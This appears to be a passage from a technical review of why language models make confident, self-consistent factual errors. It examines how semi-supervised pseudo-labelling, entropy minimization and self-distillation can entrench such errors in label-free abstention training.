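Here a is the average share of samples that give the run's most common answer, p is the accuracy of a single sample, and C is the number of possible answers. The divisor d is the share each wrong answer would receive if errors were spread evenly. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, p is 0.474 and C is 4, so d is 0.175. The measured Γ of 4.94 therefore means that, on average, about 87% of the samples in a wrong run gave the same answer.

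To find out what a fixed preference would produce, they estimate how often the model gives each answer from its other runs on the same question. They then simulate independent draws with those frequencies and recompute Γ for the simulated runs that end in a wrong consensus. The ratio of simulated to observed Γ is φ. For example, suppose the other runs contain 60% "Sydney", 30% "Canberra" and 10% "Melbourne". Independent draws would produce about 60% agreement on "Sydney". If the observed run also has 60%, φ is 1 and the preference explains all of the agreement. If it has 90%, φ is 0.67, and a third of the agreement needs another explanation.

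Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran this analysis on five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, using GPQA Diamond and AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In all ten combinations of model and benchmark, φ was between 1.00 and 1.06. The small excess over 1 is a bias caused by estimating each preference from only three other runs. For these models, a stable preference for particular wrong answers is enough to explain the agreement. More samples from the same prompt would measure that preference more precisely but would not show that the preferred answer is wrong.

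For the GPT-4.1 family, φ was lower, at 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. The data come from different procedures, so this gap may not reflect a difference between the models. The open-weight models answered one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.7, with 32 samples per run. The GPT-4.1 answers come from Ding, with 50 samples per run and a different prompt from each participant. If one person's prompt leads the model to "Sydney" and another's leads it to "Canberra", the answers within each run will agree with each other more often than the frequencies from the other runs predict. That would lower φ even if GPT-4.1 behaved exactly like the open-weight models under any single prompt.

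A further simulation by Zhang, Tang and colleagues supports this possibility. When they let the preference vary from run to run, the simulated agreement on AIME was higher than the observed agreement, so variation between prompts could account for all of the remainder, though this doesn't prove that it did. Every GPT-4.1 result comes from one procedure and every open-weight result from the other, so no reanalysis can separate the effect of the model family from that of the sampling. That would require sampling GPT-4.1 repeatedly under the fixed procedure.

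### Is the right answer missing or out of reach?

A model that consistently prefers a wrong answer may still have learned the right one, in which case some internal trace might reveal the error without an answer key. If the model never learned the right answer, it has nothing to compare its wrong answer with.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the article's text up to where the fact appears and had it supply the missing part. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two of which went from the answer back to the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it.

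The definitions widen this gap, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two storage tests, but as a recall failure if the model missed any one of the four questions. Smaller models also lack far more of the facts. Gemma 3 lacked 85% of them at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Missing knowledge therefore probably explains more of the errors in the small models used for abstention training than in frontier models. Calderon and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results don't show how many recall failures are self-consistent.

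In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured both knowledge and confidence in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions under different prompts, including ordinary requests to be accurate. The models got between 3% and 14% of the known questions wrong, and between 9% and 43% of those errors came with high confidence, depending on the model, the dataset and the confidence measure. On these figures, at most about 6% of known questions produce a confident error. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also reports wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy on questions whose answers the models knew.

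There is some direct evidence that the right answer was still available in such cases. Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' hidden states in a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. On trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. Abstention methods based on confidence worked well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. Probes did better, but again needed labelled answers.

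Newer models also answer some questions wrongly even when they know the facts that settle them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) has models choose between two candidate answers and separately tests them on two facts that determine the choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 sometimes chose wrongly even when they got both facts right. The models' stated confidence did not reliably identify the wrong choices, and DeepSeek's was nearly the same for right and wrong choices at its low reasoning setting.

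### What a model can tell about its finished answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so self-checking caught about a third of the errors while rejecting few right answers.

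This judgement uses information that the token probabilities lack. Among the wrong answers, log-probability predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.48). The model's stated confidence reached 0.74, and a probe on the hidden state immediately after the answer reached 0.96. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues, who found that P(True) was still somewhat useful for detecting self-consistent errors when log-probability was almost useless.

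The 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict on an answer, not how well it predicts whether the answer is right, and that verdict was wrong for 68% of the errors. A label-free method that used this internal signal would make the same mistakes. On a subset of the questions, Gemma also accepted 59% of its own errors, compared with 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Part of this difference must come from the questions, since many of GPT-4o's wrong answers were to questions that Gemma could answer correctly.

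When Kumaran and colleagues asked for a second answer, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, so the model could produce some of the correct answers it had first missed. But of the 856 errors for which the model changed its answer, only about a third became right, and the internal signal predicted which ones with an AUROC of just 0.61. The model may have enough information to flag an answer as doubtful without having enough to correct it, and flagging would be enough for abstention. Abstention would still miss the two thirds of errors that the model does not flag.

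### Misconceptions, rare names and misread questions

Tan and colleagues don't establish what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for another possible cause, learned associations. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where he studied.

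To find errors associated with the subject of a question, Cheang and colleagues prevented the model from using the subject's name when it produced the answer and measured how much its predicted answers changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated. The probability of the answer separated the other errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.86, but its AUROC for associated errors was 0.49, which is about chance. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.93 for the other errors and 0.69 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, and to a lesser extent whether the answer is true.

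Errors about rare names mostly occur without a strong association. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers, 94% of Llama's answers were errors without a strong association and 1% were errors with one. For the most-read subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%. The invented birthdays that Kalai and colleagues describe fit this pattern. Uncertainty signals therefore work best on obscure subjects and worst on familiar ones, where users may be least inclined to check.

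Obscurity may affect frontier models differently. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from Calderon and colleagues' least-read pages, but without reasoning it recalled only 63% of those facts, compared with 85% for the most-read pages. A model that has stored a fact but cannot retrieve it might show uncertainty, or it might confidently give a related, better-known answer, and their measurements cannot distinguish the two.

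Errors from misreading the question are harder to isolate. In one of Simhi and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 9B correctly names a solid with five flat faces as a pentahedron, but answers "pentagon" when the prompt also tells it to be fully correct and factual. The model seems to have missed the word "solid", although the example doesn't prove that. The effect of option order in Ding's data also suggests that the form of a question can by itself make sampled answers agree. Rewording the question could expose some of these errors that resampling misses, but not all of them, because Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors recurred across prompts considerably more often than randomly chosen errors did.

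Later training may also raise the confidence of existing errors. About a fifth of Mistral-7B's errors on known questions had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

Errors that come from learned associations are hard to train a model to refuse, even when an answer key sorts the training questions correctly. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions it got wrong and to keep answering 1,000 it got right. When trained on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those with associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate to only 33%, because the model's hidden states contained little information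 that distinguished new errors of this kind from things it knew.

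## What did semi-supervised learning find about models that learn from their own labels?

Image researchers trained models on their own guesses long before anyone tried it with language models. Photographs are plentiful but labels are expensive, so semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, and the model supplies the targets for the unlabelled ones. These classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes, such as ten kinds of object, whereas a language model writes free text. Most of them also had some true labels. But the training losses are nearly the same as in label-free abstention tuning, and researchers have had two decades to study what happens to the models' mistakes.

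### Entropy minimization and pseudo-labels

A classifier that models only the probability of a label given an input learns nothing from an input without a label, because any prediction fits it equally well. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, got round this with an assumption: classes overlap little, so a good classifier should be fairly sure about most inputs. They turned the assumption into a penalty on entropy:

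L = −Σ_labelled ln p(y | x) + λ Σ_unlabelled H(x), where H(x) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the probability of class k, and λ sets how much the unlabelled examples count. A classifier is least sure near its decision boundary, where it switches from one class to another. The penalty therefore moves the boundary into regions with few unlabelled examples. This helps if sparse regions separate the classes, as when pictures of cats and dogs form two dense groups with few ambiguous pictures in between.

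On artificial data with one cluster per class, a classifier that ignored the unlabelled examples had an average error of 14.9%. Adding the entropy penalty reduced the error to 14.1%, and knowing every label reduced it to 10.4%. The penalty therefore gave less than a fifth of the improvement that full labelling did. It helped most when the clusters were well separated.

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, used a simpler rule for neural networks. For each unlabelled example, take the class with the highest predicted probability and train on it as if it were true:

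L = cross-entropy on true labels + α(t) × cross-entropy on pseudo-labels

The network recomputes its pseudo-labels at every weight update. The pseudo-labels' share of the training loss is set by a coefficient, α(t), that starts at zero and later rises to 3, so the network learns from the true labels before its own guesses count. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 true labels and from 8.6% to 5.0% with 600.

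Lee calls the method equivalent to entropy minimization, since both drive predictions toward certainty. In the experiment with 600 labels, the average entropy on unlabelled digits fell from 0.035 to 0.007. But the two losses differ in how strongly they push predictions during training, and this affects which mistakes they reinforce.

### Which mistakes get the hardest push

Take a classifier with two classes. Its logit z is the score of the class it prefers minus the score of the other, and the preferred class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The entropy is H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its slope follows from the chain rule:

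dH/dp = −ln(p/(1 − p)) = −z
dp/dz = p(1 − p)
dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p)

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so entropy minimization raises z in proportion to z·p(1 − p). A hard pseudo-label treats the preferred class as certain. Its loss is −ln p, which has slope −(1 − p), so training on it raises z in proportion to 1 − p.

| Probability p of the preferred class | Logit z | Push from entropy minimization | Push from a hard pseudo-label |
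|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.097 | 0.40 |
| 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.224 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.045 | 0.01 |

Like the fine-tuning loss described earlier, the formulas for entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling don't include the right answer. *ZeroSiam* (2025) also makes this point about entropy minimization. The push from entropy minimization is zero at p = 0.5, peaks near 0.82 and fades toward certainty, whereas the push from a pseudo-label is greatest when the model is undecided.

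Training therefore strengthens half-confident mistakes the most. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.60 and a step raises its logit by 0.40, the probability becomes 0.69. At 0.99, the corresponding step is 0.01 and the probability only reaches 0.9901, so very confident mistakes stay mostly unchanged.

This suggests that the cut-off in abstention training also affects how strongly the model's errors are reinforced. A strict cut-off keeps mostly answers that have little room to become more probable, so it should preserve confident errors more than it strengthens them. A loose cut-off also admits half-confident errors, which training reinforces much more strongly. However, the calculation treats each example separately, although all examples share the same weights. Many small updates in one direction could therefore add up, and training on one question can change the answer to another.

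With more than two classes, entropy minimization changes the score of class k in proportion to p_k(ln p_k + H). Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove that this change is always largest for the top class. If a model gives "Sydney" 0.45, "Canberra" 0.40 and "Melbourne" 0.15, the changes are proportional to +0.095, +0.038 and −0.133. "Canberra" rises less than "Sydney", so the wrong answer's lead grows. On the same scale, a hard pseudo-label would raise "Sydney" by 0.55 and lower "Canberra" by 0.40.

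### Confirmation bias

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a network trains on its own predicted labels, called pseudo-labels, over hundreds of passes through the data. They use "confirmation bias" to mean overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels. The network learns its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them, and the mistakes then become harder to correct.

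Arazo and colleagues first trained their networks for ten passes on the labelled images alone. From then on, they stored the networks' predicted probabilities for every unlabelled image and used them as targets in the next pass. These targets are soft pseudo-labels, which keep the whole distribution (for example, 70% cat and 30% dog), whereas a hard pseudo-label keeps only the most likely class, "cat". They report that soft labels worked better than hard ones but give no figures for the difference.

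With a soft label, the push in the two-class case is instead q − p, where q is the stored probability and p is the current one. The push is zero until the prediction moves, so a soft label alone holds the prediction in place. Arazo and colleagues found that this guidance could be too weak, so they added the entropy penalty, which restores the push toward the preferred class. They also added a second penalty to discourage the network from assigning every image to one class.

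They illustrate the problem with "two moons", a toy dataset of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, with four labelled points in each. The right boundary is a curve between the crescents. Naive pseudo-labelling produces a straight line that cuts off part of each crescent, and the model then trains on the points on the wrong side as examples of the wrong class. Two changes to the method make the boundary curve between the crescents.

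The first is mixup, which trains on blends of two examples. An image made of 70% of one picture and 30% of another gets their two labels in the same proportions, so the training target rarely puts all the probability on one class. The second sets a minimum number of images with true labels in each batch, the group of images used for one weight update. When only 500 CIFAR-10 images have true labels, an ordinary batch of 100 contains about one of them. Arazo and colleagues raised this to at least 16. The table gives validation errors in per cent. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of object and CIFAR-100 has a hundred.

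| Training on pseudo-labels | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 52.4 | 11.4 | 48.5 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 | 46.6 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 | 41.8 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 | 38.8 |

With 500 labels, mixup and a minimum number of true labels per batch each remove 17 to 20 points of error, and together they remove 39. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, mixup accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and the minimum adds less than a point. The minimum therefore helps more when true labels are scarce. Repeating those labels more often does not always help, however. With 500 labels, a minimum of 64 per batch gave an error of 19.4%.

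Naive pseudo-labelling may have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained only on the 500 labels got 43.6% of the test images wrong, compared with the 52.4% given above for naive pseudo-labelling. The comparison is loose, because the labels-only network also had stronger regularization and a different set of images. With 4,000 labels, naive pseudo-labelling did better, with an error rate of 11.4% compared with 19.3% for the labels alone. Pseudo-labelling can apparently help or harm, depending on how good the model is when it starts to label.

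At every pass, Arazo and colleagues measured how certain the network was about the images it currently got wrong, using the distance of its predictions from an even spread over the classes. This certainty rose sharply during naive training, but the set of wrong images changes from pass to pass. If training corrects the least certain mistakes first, the average certainty of the remaining ones rises even if no single mistake becomes more certain. Mixup left fewer mistakes and those were less certain, which such a selection effect would not predict, so at least part of the rise probably reflects individual mistakes becoming more certain. Confirming this would require following the same wrong images from start to finish, and a language model would need the same kind of test.

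The architecture also mattered. With both changes and 500 labels, the Wide ResNet-28-2 network still had a 29.5% error rate, because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels before it had properly learned the true ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and stronger image augmentation reduced the error rate to 10.9%.

### Early mistakes and confident mistakes

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, looked at when in training the damage happens. They ran FlexMatch, a stronger pseudo-labelling method, on a two-moons dataset for 200 iterations. With 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, the pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate, but with two per class they were clearly less accurate. In general, training corrected the pseudo-labels only slightly after the first 25 iterations. Wen and colleagues then added better pseudo-labels, obtained by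 clustering the points, for only five passes through the data, and this helped more at the start than a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Abstention methods with a frozen signal fix all their targets before the first update, so the quality of the model's first answers should matter even more for these methods.

A confidence threshold is the usual protection against bad pseudo-labels, and it resembles the cut-off in abstention training. *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues, 2023) tested this protection on data less tidy than the standard benchmarks. In one version of MNIST, most digits were ambiguous, such as a shape between a 4 and a 9. Under FixMatch, another common method, more than 40% of the pseudo-labels that passed the threshold were wrong until the labelled set exceeded 200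 images.

A network trained only on 250 randomly chosen labels got 82.3% of ordinary test digits right. Three methods that also used a large pool of unlabelled digits did worse. Plain pseudo-labelling with a 95% confidence threshold got 75.9%, FlexMatch 74.8% and FixMatch 71.3%.

A model can also learn poorly from accurate pseudo-labels. On another version of MNIST, in which each digit had one very common style and many rare ones, more of FixMatch's accepted pseudo-labels were right than on ordinary MNIST, but its test accuracy levelled off lower. Gilhuber and colleagues conclude that training kept reinforcing the common style and the model did not learn the rare ones. A label-free abstention method could have a similar problem, since it keeps the questions the model already answers consistently. A low share of false targets among those questions would then be weak evidence about the questions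 it leaves out.

### When correct neighbours outvote a wrong label

Training on pseudo-labels often yields a model that is more accurate than the one that produced them, even without any added true labels. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove that this happens under certain conditions.

They call two inputs neighbours if small changes, such as a slight crop or a little noise, can make them coincide. The main condition, expansion, is that small groups of inputs have neighbourhoods much larger than themselves. Let P_i be the distribution of inputs whose true class is i, and N(V) the set V together with all its neighbours. P_i satisfies (a, c)-expansion if

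P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c·P_i(V), 1} for every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a

Suppose 5% of cat pictures carry the wrong pseudo-label "dog". If c is 5, those pictures and their neighbours make up at least 25% of cat pictures, so correctly labelled neighbours make up at least 20%.

Expansion alone corrects nothing. The training objective must also penalise a model for giving neighbours different answers. The model then has a choice. It can repeat the wrong labels on the 5%, and either pay the penalty for inconsistency or extend the mistake to the correctly labelled 20%. Or it can contradict the wrong labels, which costs less. The proof turns this comparison into a bound. If G is the model that produced the pseudo-labels and Ĝ is the best model under the new objective, then

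error(Ĝ) ≤ 2/(c − 1) × error(G) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where μ is the share of inputs that have a very near neighbour in another class. With c = 5, μ = 0 and 15% wrong pseudo-labels, the new model makes at most 7.5% errors. If μ is 1%, the bound rises to 10%. At c = 3 the first factor is 1, and the guarantee of improvement disappears. The theorem therefore requires c above 3, and also that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class.

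Wei and colleagues argue that natural images plausibly meet the expansion condition. They searched the output of an image generator and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified pictures. Other proofs rely on different conditions. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a result for linear classifiers with two classes in which self-training finds the true rule with fewer labelled examples if it starts from a good enough point and has enough unlabelled data.

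Factual questions fit these conditions badly. A question's natural neighbours are its rewordings, and its natural class is the set of questions with the same right answer. A model that consistently names Sydney as Australia's capital gives most rewordings the same wrong answer, so far more than a third of that class is mislabelled, and few neighbours have the right label needed to correct the error. Simhi and colleagues' finding that confident errors tend to recur across prompts supports this. The label-free recipes described earlier also don't penalise a model for answering neighbouring questions differently. This kind of correction is more likely to work on inconsistent errors, where some rewordings get the right answer, but an uncertainty signal can often flag those anyway.

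### Clusters that answer a different question

Self-training can also fail when the data form clear groups but the groups have little to do with the labels. This happens with spurious features, which are easy to learn and often accompany the right answer without determining it. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. It would then confidently label a sheep in a meadow as a cow, and training on that pseudo-label would reinforce its reliance on grass.

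Grandvalet and Bengio tested a simple version of this case by drawing the true class boundary through the middle of each of their two clusters, so that cluster membership no longer indicated the class. A mixture model, which fits one cluster to each class, got steadily worse as they added unlabelled data. The entropy method did about as well as a classifier trained on the labels alone, because they chose λ by testing on labelled examples. This gave a λ close to zero, so the unlabelled data had almost no effect. The entropy alone would not have shown that the clusters were misleading.

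Grandvalet and Bengio also tested a more natural example, which was recognising seven expressions in a collection of face photographs with several pictures of each person. A method that spread labels between similar pictures got 63.8% wrong, compared with 53.6% for a classifier that ignored the unlabelled pictures. They suggest that the first method matched people's identities instead of their expressions. Copying the label of the nearest labelled picture did about as badly, so the problem was the measure of similarity, and unlabelled pictures did not fix it. Cheang and colleagues found errors with a similar structure in language models, which associate "Chicago" with "Obama" whatever the question is.

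### Entropy minimization at test time

In the methods so far, true labels help correct the model's mistakes. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a trained classifier without true labels, while the classifier is in use, to new conditions such as blurred or noisy pictures. For each incoming batch, it recomputes the averages that the network uses to normalise its internal features. It then takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the predictions, changing only the parameters that scale and shift those features, which make up less than 1% of the total.

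On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the error fell from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recomputing the averages alone brought it to 17.3%, so entropy minimization contributed only the last three points. On corrupted pictures from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, entropy minimization lowered the error by about six points, from 49.9% to 44.0%.

Tent's effect also depended on how accurate the network was at the start. A network trained on photographs of house numbers misread 18.2% of handwritten digits, and Tent reduced this to 10.0% in one pass. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, it misread 71.3%, and Tent raised this to 79.8%.

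The original rationale was that confident predictions are more often right, so strengthening them should help. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing the 45% of pictures that the network initially classified correctly and running Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate pictures rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when nothing was removed. When they removed every picture whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy still rose by 7.9 points.

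This counts against the view that a model trained on its own errors must get worse. Press and colleagues explain it by looking at how the network represents each picture internally, as a point in a space of many dimensions. Entropy minimization pulls these points into tighter groups. At first the groups stay close to where the network put the same classes during its original training, and accuracy improves. After many more steps, the groups are still tight but have drifted away from those positions, and accuracy falls. Across the corrupted datasets, the points became better clustered in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. Tighter groups, and the confidence that comes with them, are therefore a poor guide to whether training is still helping.

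The early gain probably depends on noise distorting every picture in much the same way, so that one small adjustment can correct many predictions at once, including predictions for pictures that the model never trained on. A model's mistakes about Australia's capital and about a stranger's birthday have no such common distortion. Tent also recomputes its predictions at each step, so its prediction for a picture can change, whereas a wrong pseudo-label stays wrong if it is frozen.

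Wang and colleagues recognised that a single prediction can reach zero entropy by putting all its probability on whichever class is already ahead. They expected training on whole batches with shared parameters to prevent this, but if one class leads for every picture in the batch, it doesn't. Kang and Guo show how that can happen in vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. Noise makes the internal features of different pictures more alike, so the same description comes out on top for many of them. Once class k leads for every picture in a batch, its average probability satisfies

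average p_k ≥ exp(−average entropy)

If training brings the average entropy down to 0.1, that class must hold at least 90% of the probability.

Kang and Guo ran Tent on seven such models with corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, and six collapsed on at least some kinds of corruption. In those cases, Tent put between 61% and 96% of the pictures, depending on the model, into one class whose true share was 10%. For CLIP ViT-B/16, a widely used model, the collapse doesn't show in the average accuracy over all corruptions, which rose slightly from 61.2% to 62.0%. Accuracy rose from 76% to 85% on weather effects but fell from 45% to 24% on noise. Pictures that the model had classified correctly moved to the wrong class, which in the terms used for language models means that the errors spread. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which deals with medical images, also traces the failure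 to classes that merge before adaptation begins.

Collapse does not always happen. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and finds that Tent gives the largest average benefit, mostly on the noisiest pictures, with no collapse over 256 batches. Kang and Guo's models collapsed within about 50 batches, so run length does not explain the different results. Differences between the models are a more likely cause.

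Dropping uncertain predictions, as abstention training does, has mixed effects. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) attributes collapse partly to large, noisy gradients from high-entropy examples. Its method, SAR, trains only on low-entropy examples and also steadies the updates. In Kang and Guo's tests, SAR raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 to 67.4%, compared with 62.0% for Tent. On ConvNeXt-CLIP, Tent reduced accuracy from 64.2% to 41.5%, and SAR reduced it to 11.9%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Kang and Guo used the published settings for every model, so a better-tuned SAR might have lost less accuracy.

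## What does supervised fine-tuning on its own answers do to a model's confidence?

Training a model on its own answers need not make it more confident. If the answers are random samples from the model's unaltered distribution, the pushes from different answers cancel on average. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y, and ∇ the gradient with respect to its weights. Because ∇ log p(y) = ∇p(y)/p(y), the average gradient over sampled answers is

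E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ_y p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ_y ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 as Australia's capital and "Canberra" 0.2. Training on "Sydney" increases its lead over "Canberra" in proportion to 0.2, and training on "Canberra" reduces that lead in proportion to 0.8. When the targets are sampled from the model, "Sydney" comes up four times as often, so the average change is proportional to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the model gives "Sydney" probability p and "Sydney" makes up a share q of the targets, the average change is proportional to q − p, the same as from a soft pseudo-label. The model gains confidence on average only if its preferred answer's share of the targets is larger than the probability the model already gives that answer.

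| Source of the targets | Share that are "Sydney" (q) | Average push (q − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at temperature 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Samples at temperature 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Samples at temperature 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.20 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0.20 |

The label-free abstention recipes belong in the last two rows of the table because Tjandra and colleagues generate their answer targets at a temperature of 0.1 and Asaria and colleagues use greedy answers. Filtering can have the same effect. If training keeps only sampled answers with a probability above 0.5, "Canberra" never appears and q is 1. But the abstention recipes filter out whole questions rather than individual answers, so on the questions they keep, any increase in confidence comes from the low-temperature or greedy decoding.

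*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) uses the zero-gradient argument to explain its experiments, but notes that the argument covers only the expected update at the current weights. Finite samples and the optimiser add noise, so the argument rules out systematic drift but not all change.

### How the sampling temperature gets into the weights

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model reproduces the distribution of its targets. Samples at temperature T have probabilities proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability at temperature 1.0, so a model that fitted them perfectly would behave at temperature 1.0 as the original did at T. Sampling the new model at a second temperature would then be equivalent to sampling the original at the product of the two temperatures. In the example, perfect training on samples at 0.5 raises the probability of "Sydney" from 0.80 to 0.94.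 Sampling the trained model at 0.5 raises it to 0.996, the same as sampling the original at 0.25.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They fine-tuned models on the models' own unchecked solutions to programming problems, using one solution per problem. In runs that varied only the two temperatures, a curve based on the product of the temperatures explained about three quarters of the variation in accuracy.

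This suggests a way that semantic-entropy tuning could entrench errors. Tjandra and colleagues compute the entropy at a temperature of 1.0, where the original model's answers may vary, but generate the training targets at 0.1. If a model learned those targets perfectly, its answers would vary as little at 1.0 as the original model's did at 0.1. Entropy recomputed from the tuned model would then miss errors that the original model's entropy had caught. The real effect should be weaker, because Tjandra and colleagues report that their tuned models could not fit the targets exactly. They report results for errors and refusals, but not the tuned models' entropy.

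Training a model on its own unchecked answers can also improve it. After such training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3% of recent programming problems, up from 42.4%. Adjusting the original model's sampling temperature raised its score to only 43.5%. The share solved within five attempts rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the solutions had not become uniform. Zhang, Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to places in a program where only one token is correct but unlikely alternatives still hold some probability. Training on samples that exclude unlikely tokens removes those alternatives, while preserving variety where several tokens would work. The gain is probably smaller for short factual answers, since removing unlikely alternatives doesn't help if the model's preferred answer is wrong.

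### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues tested self-training on factual questions, with no cut-off and no refusals. In each round, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 trivia and search-engine questions once each, with reasoning switched off. The researchers then fine-tuned it with LoRA for two passes over all its answers, right or wrong, and used the resulting model in the next round. The model sampled answers at temperature 1.0, but with top-p truncation, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

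Sumit and colleagues measure confidence as the probability the model gives its chosen option on 600 multiple-choice exam questions from outside the training pool. The starting model answered 57.3% correctly with an average confidence of 96.3%. Anything that lowers the confidence of such an overconfident model reduces its calibration error, and its confidence has little room to rise. They therefore calibrate the starting model first, using labels on half of the questions to find a temperature that brings its confidence close to its accuracy. They keep this temperature for the final model and report its drift, which is mean confidence minus accuracy on the other half.

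After five rounds, accuracy was 56.7% and AUROC had fallen from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within noise. Confidence had changed more clearly, with a drift of +0.049, or about five points of overconfidence. On the training questions, the average entropy of the model's token predictions fell by about 20.5% each round, from 0.293 to 0.117 over four rounds.

Although AUROC stayed stable, accuracy in the most confident fifth of the test questions fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Errors in this group of 120, which matters most under a strict cut-off, rose from 16 to an average of 24. Because the later model selects a different 120 questions, the additional errors could be old ones that gained confidence or new ones on questions the model used to get right. Wrong training answers are most directly at risk of gaining confidence, but the study reports only an average entropy over right and wrong training answers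 together.

Sumit and colleagues attribute the falling entropy to two departures from the zero-gradient case: truncated sampling and a second training pass. Truncation makes sampling greedy whenever one token has a probability of at least 0.95, which applied to 73% of steps at the start and 90% at the end. The second pass fits the same sampled answer again, which pulls the model toward that answer rather than toward its whole distribution. Turning off truncation raised the entropy kept per round from 0.795 to 0.856, and training for only one pass instead raised it to 0.944. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, as the derivation predicts, but they ran this version only once.

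They conclude that repetition causes most of the sharpening. But part of the benefit of a single pass comes from making fewer updates. A control that made two passes over half of the answers, with the same number of updates as one pass over all of them, kept 0.881, which is more than half of the improvement.

### Seven other versions of the loop

Sumit and colleagues ran seven other versions three times each, including the control and the single pass. Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above 0.9. An entropy bonus rewards less certain predictions. Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's predicted probability, so tokens the model predicts confidently count for little. Another version trains on two untruncated samples per question. The last replaces half of the model's answers with reference answers from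 the datasets, which requires an answer key.

| Version | Entropy kept per round | AUROC | Drift | Accuracy in the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.711 | 0 | 86.7% |
| Standard loop | 0.795 | 0.704 | +0.049 | 80.0% |
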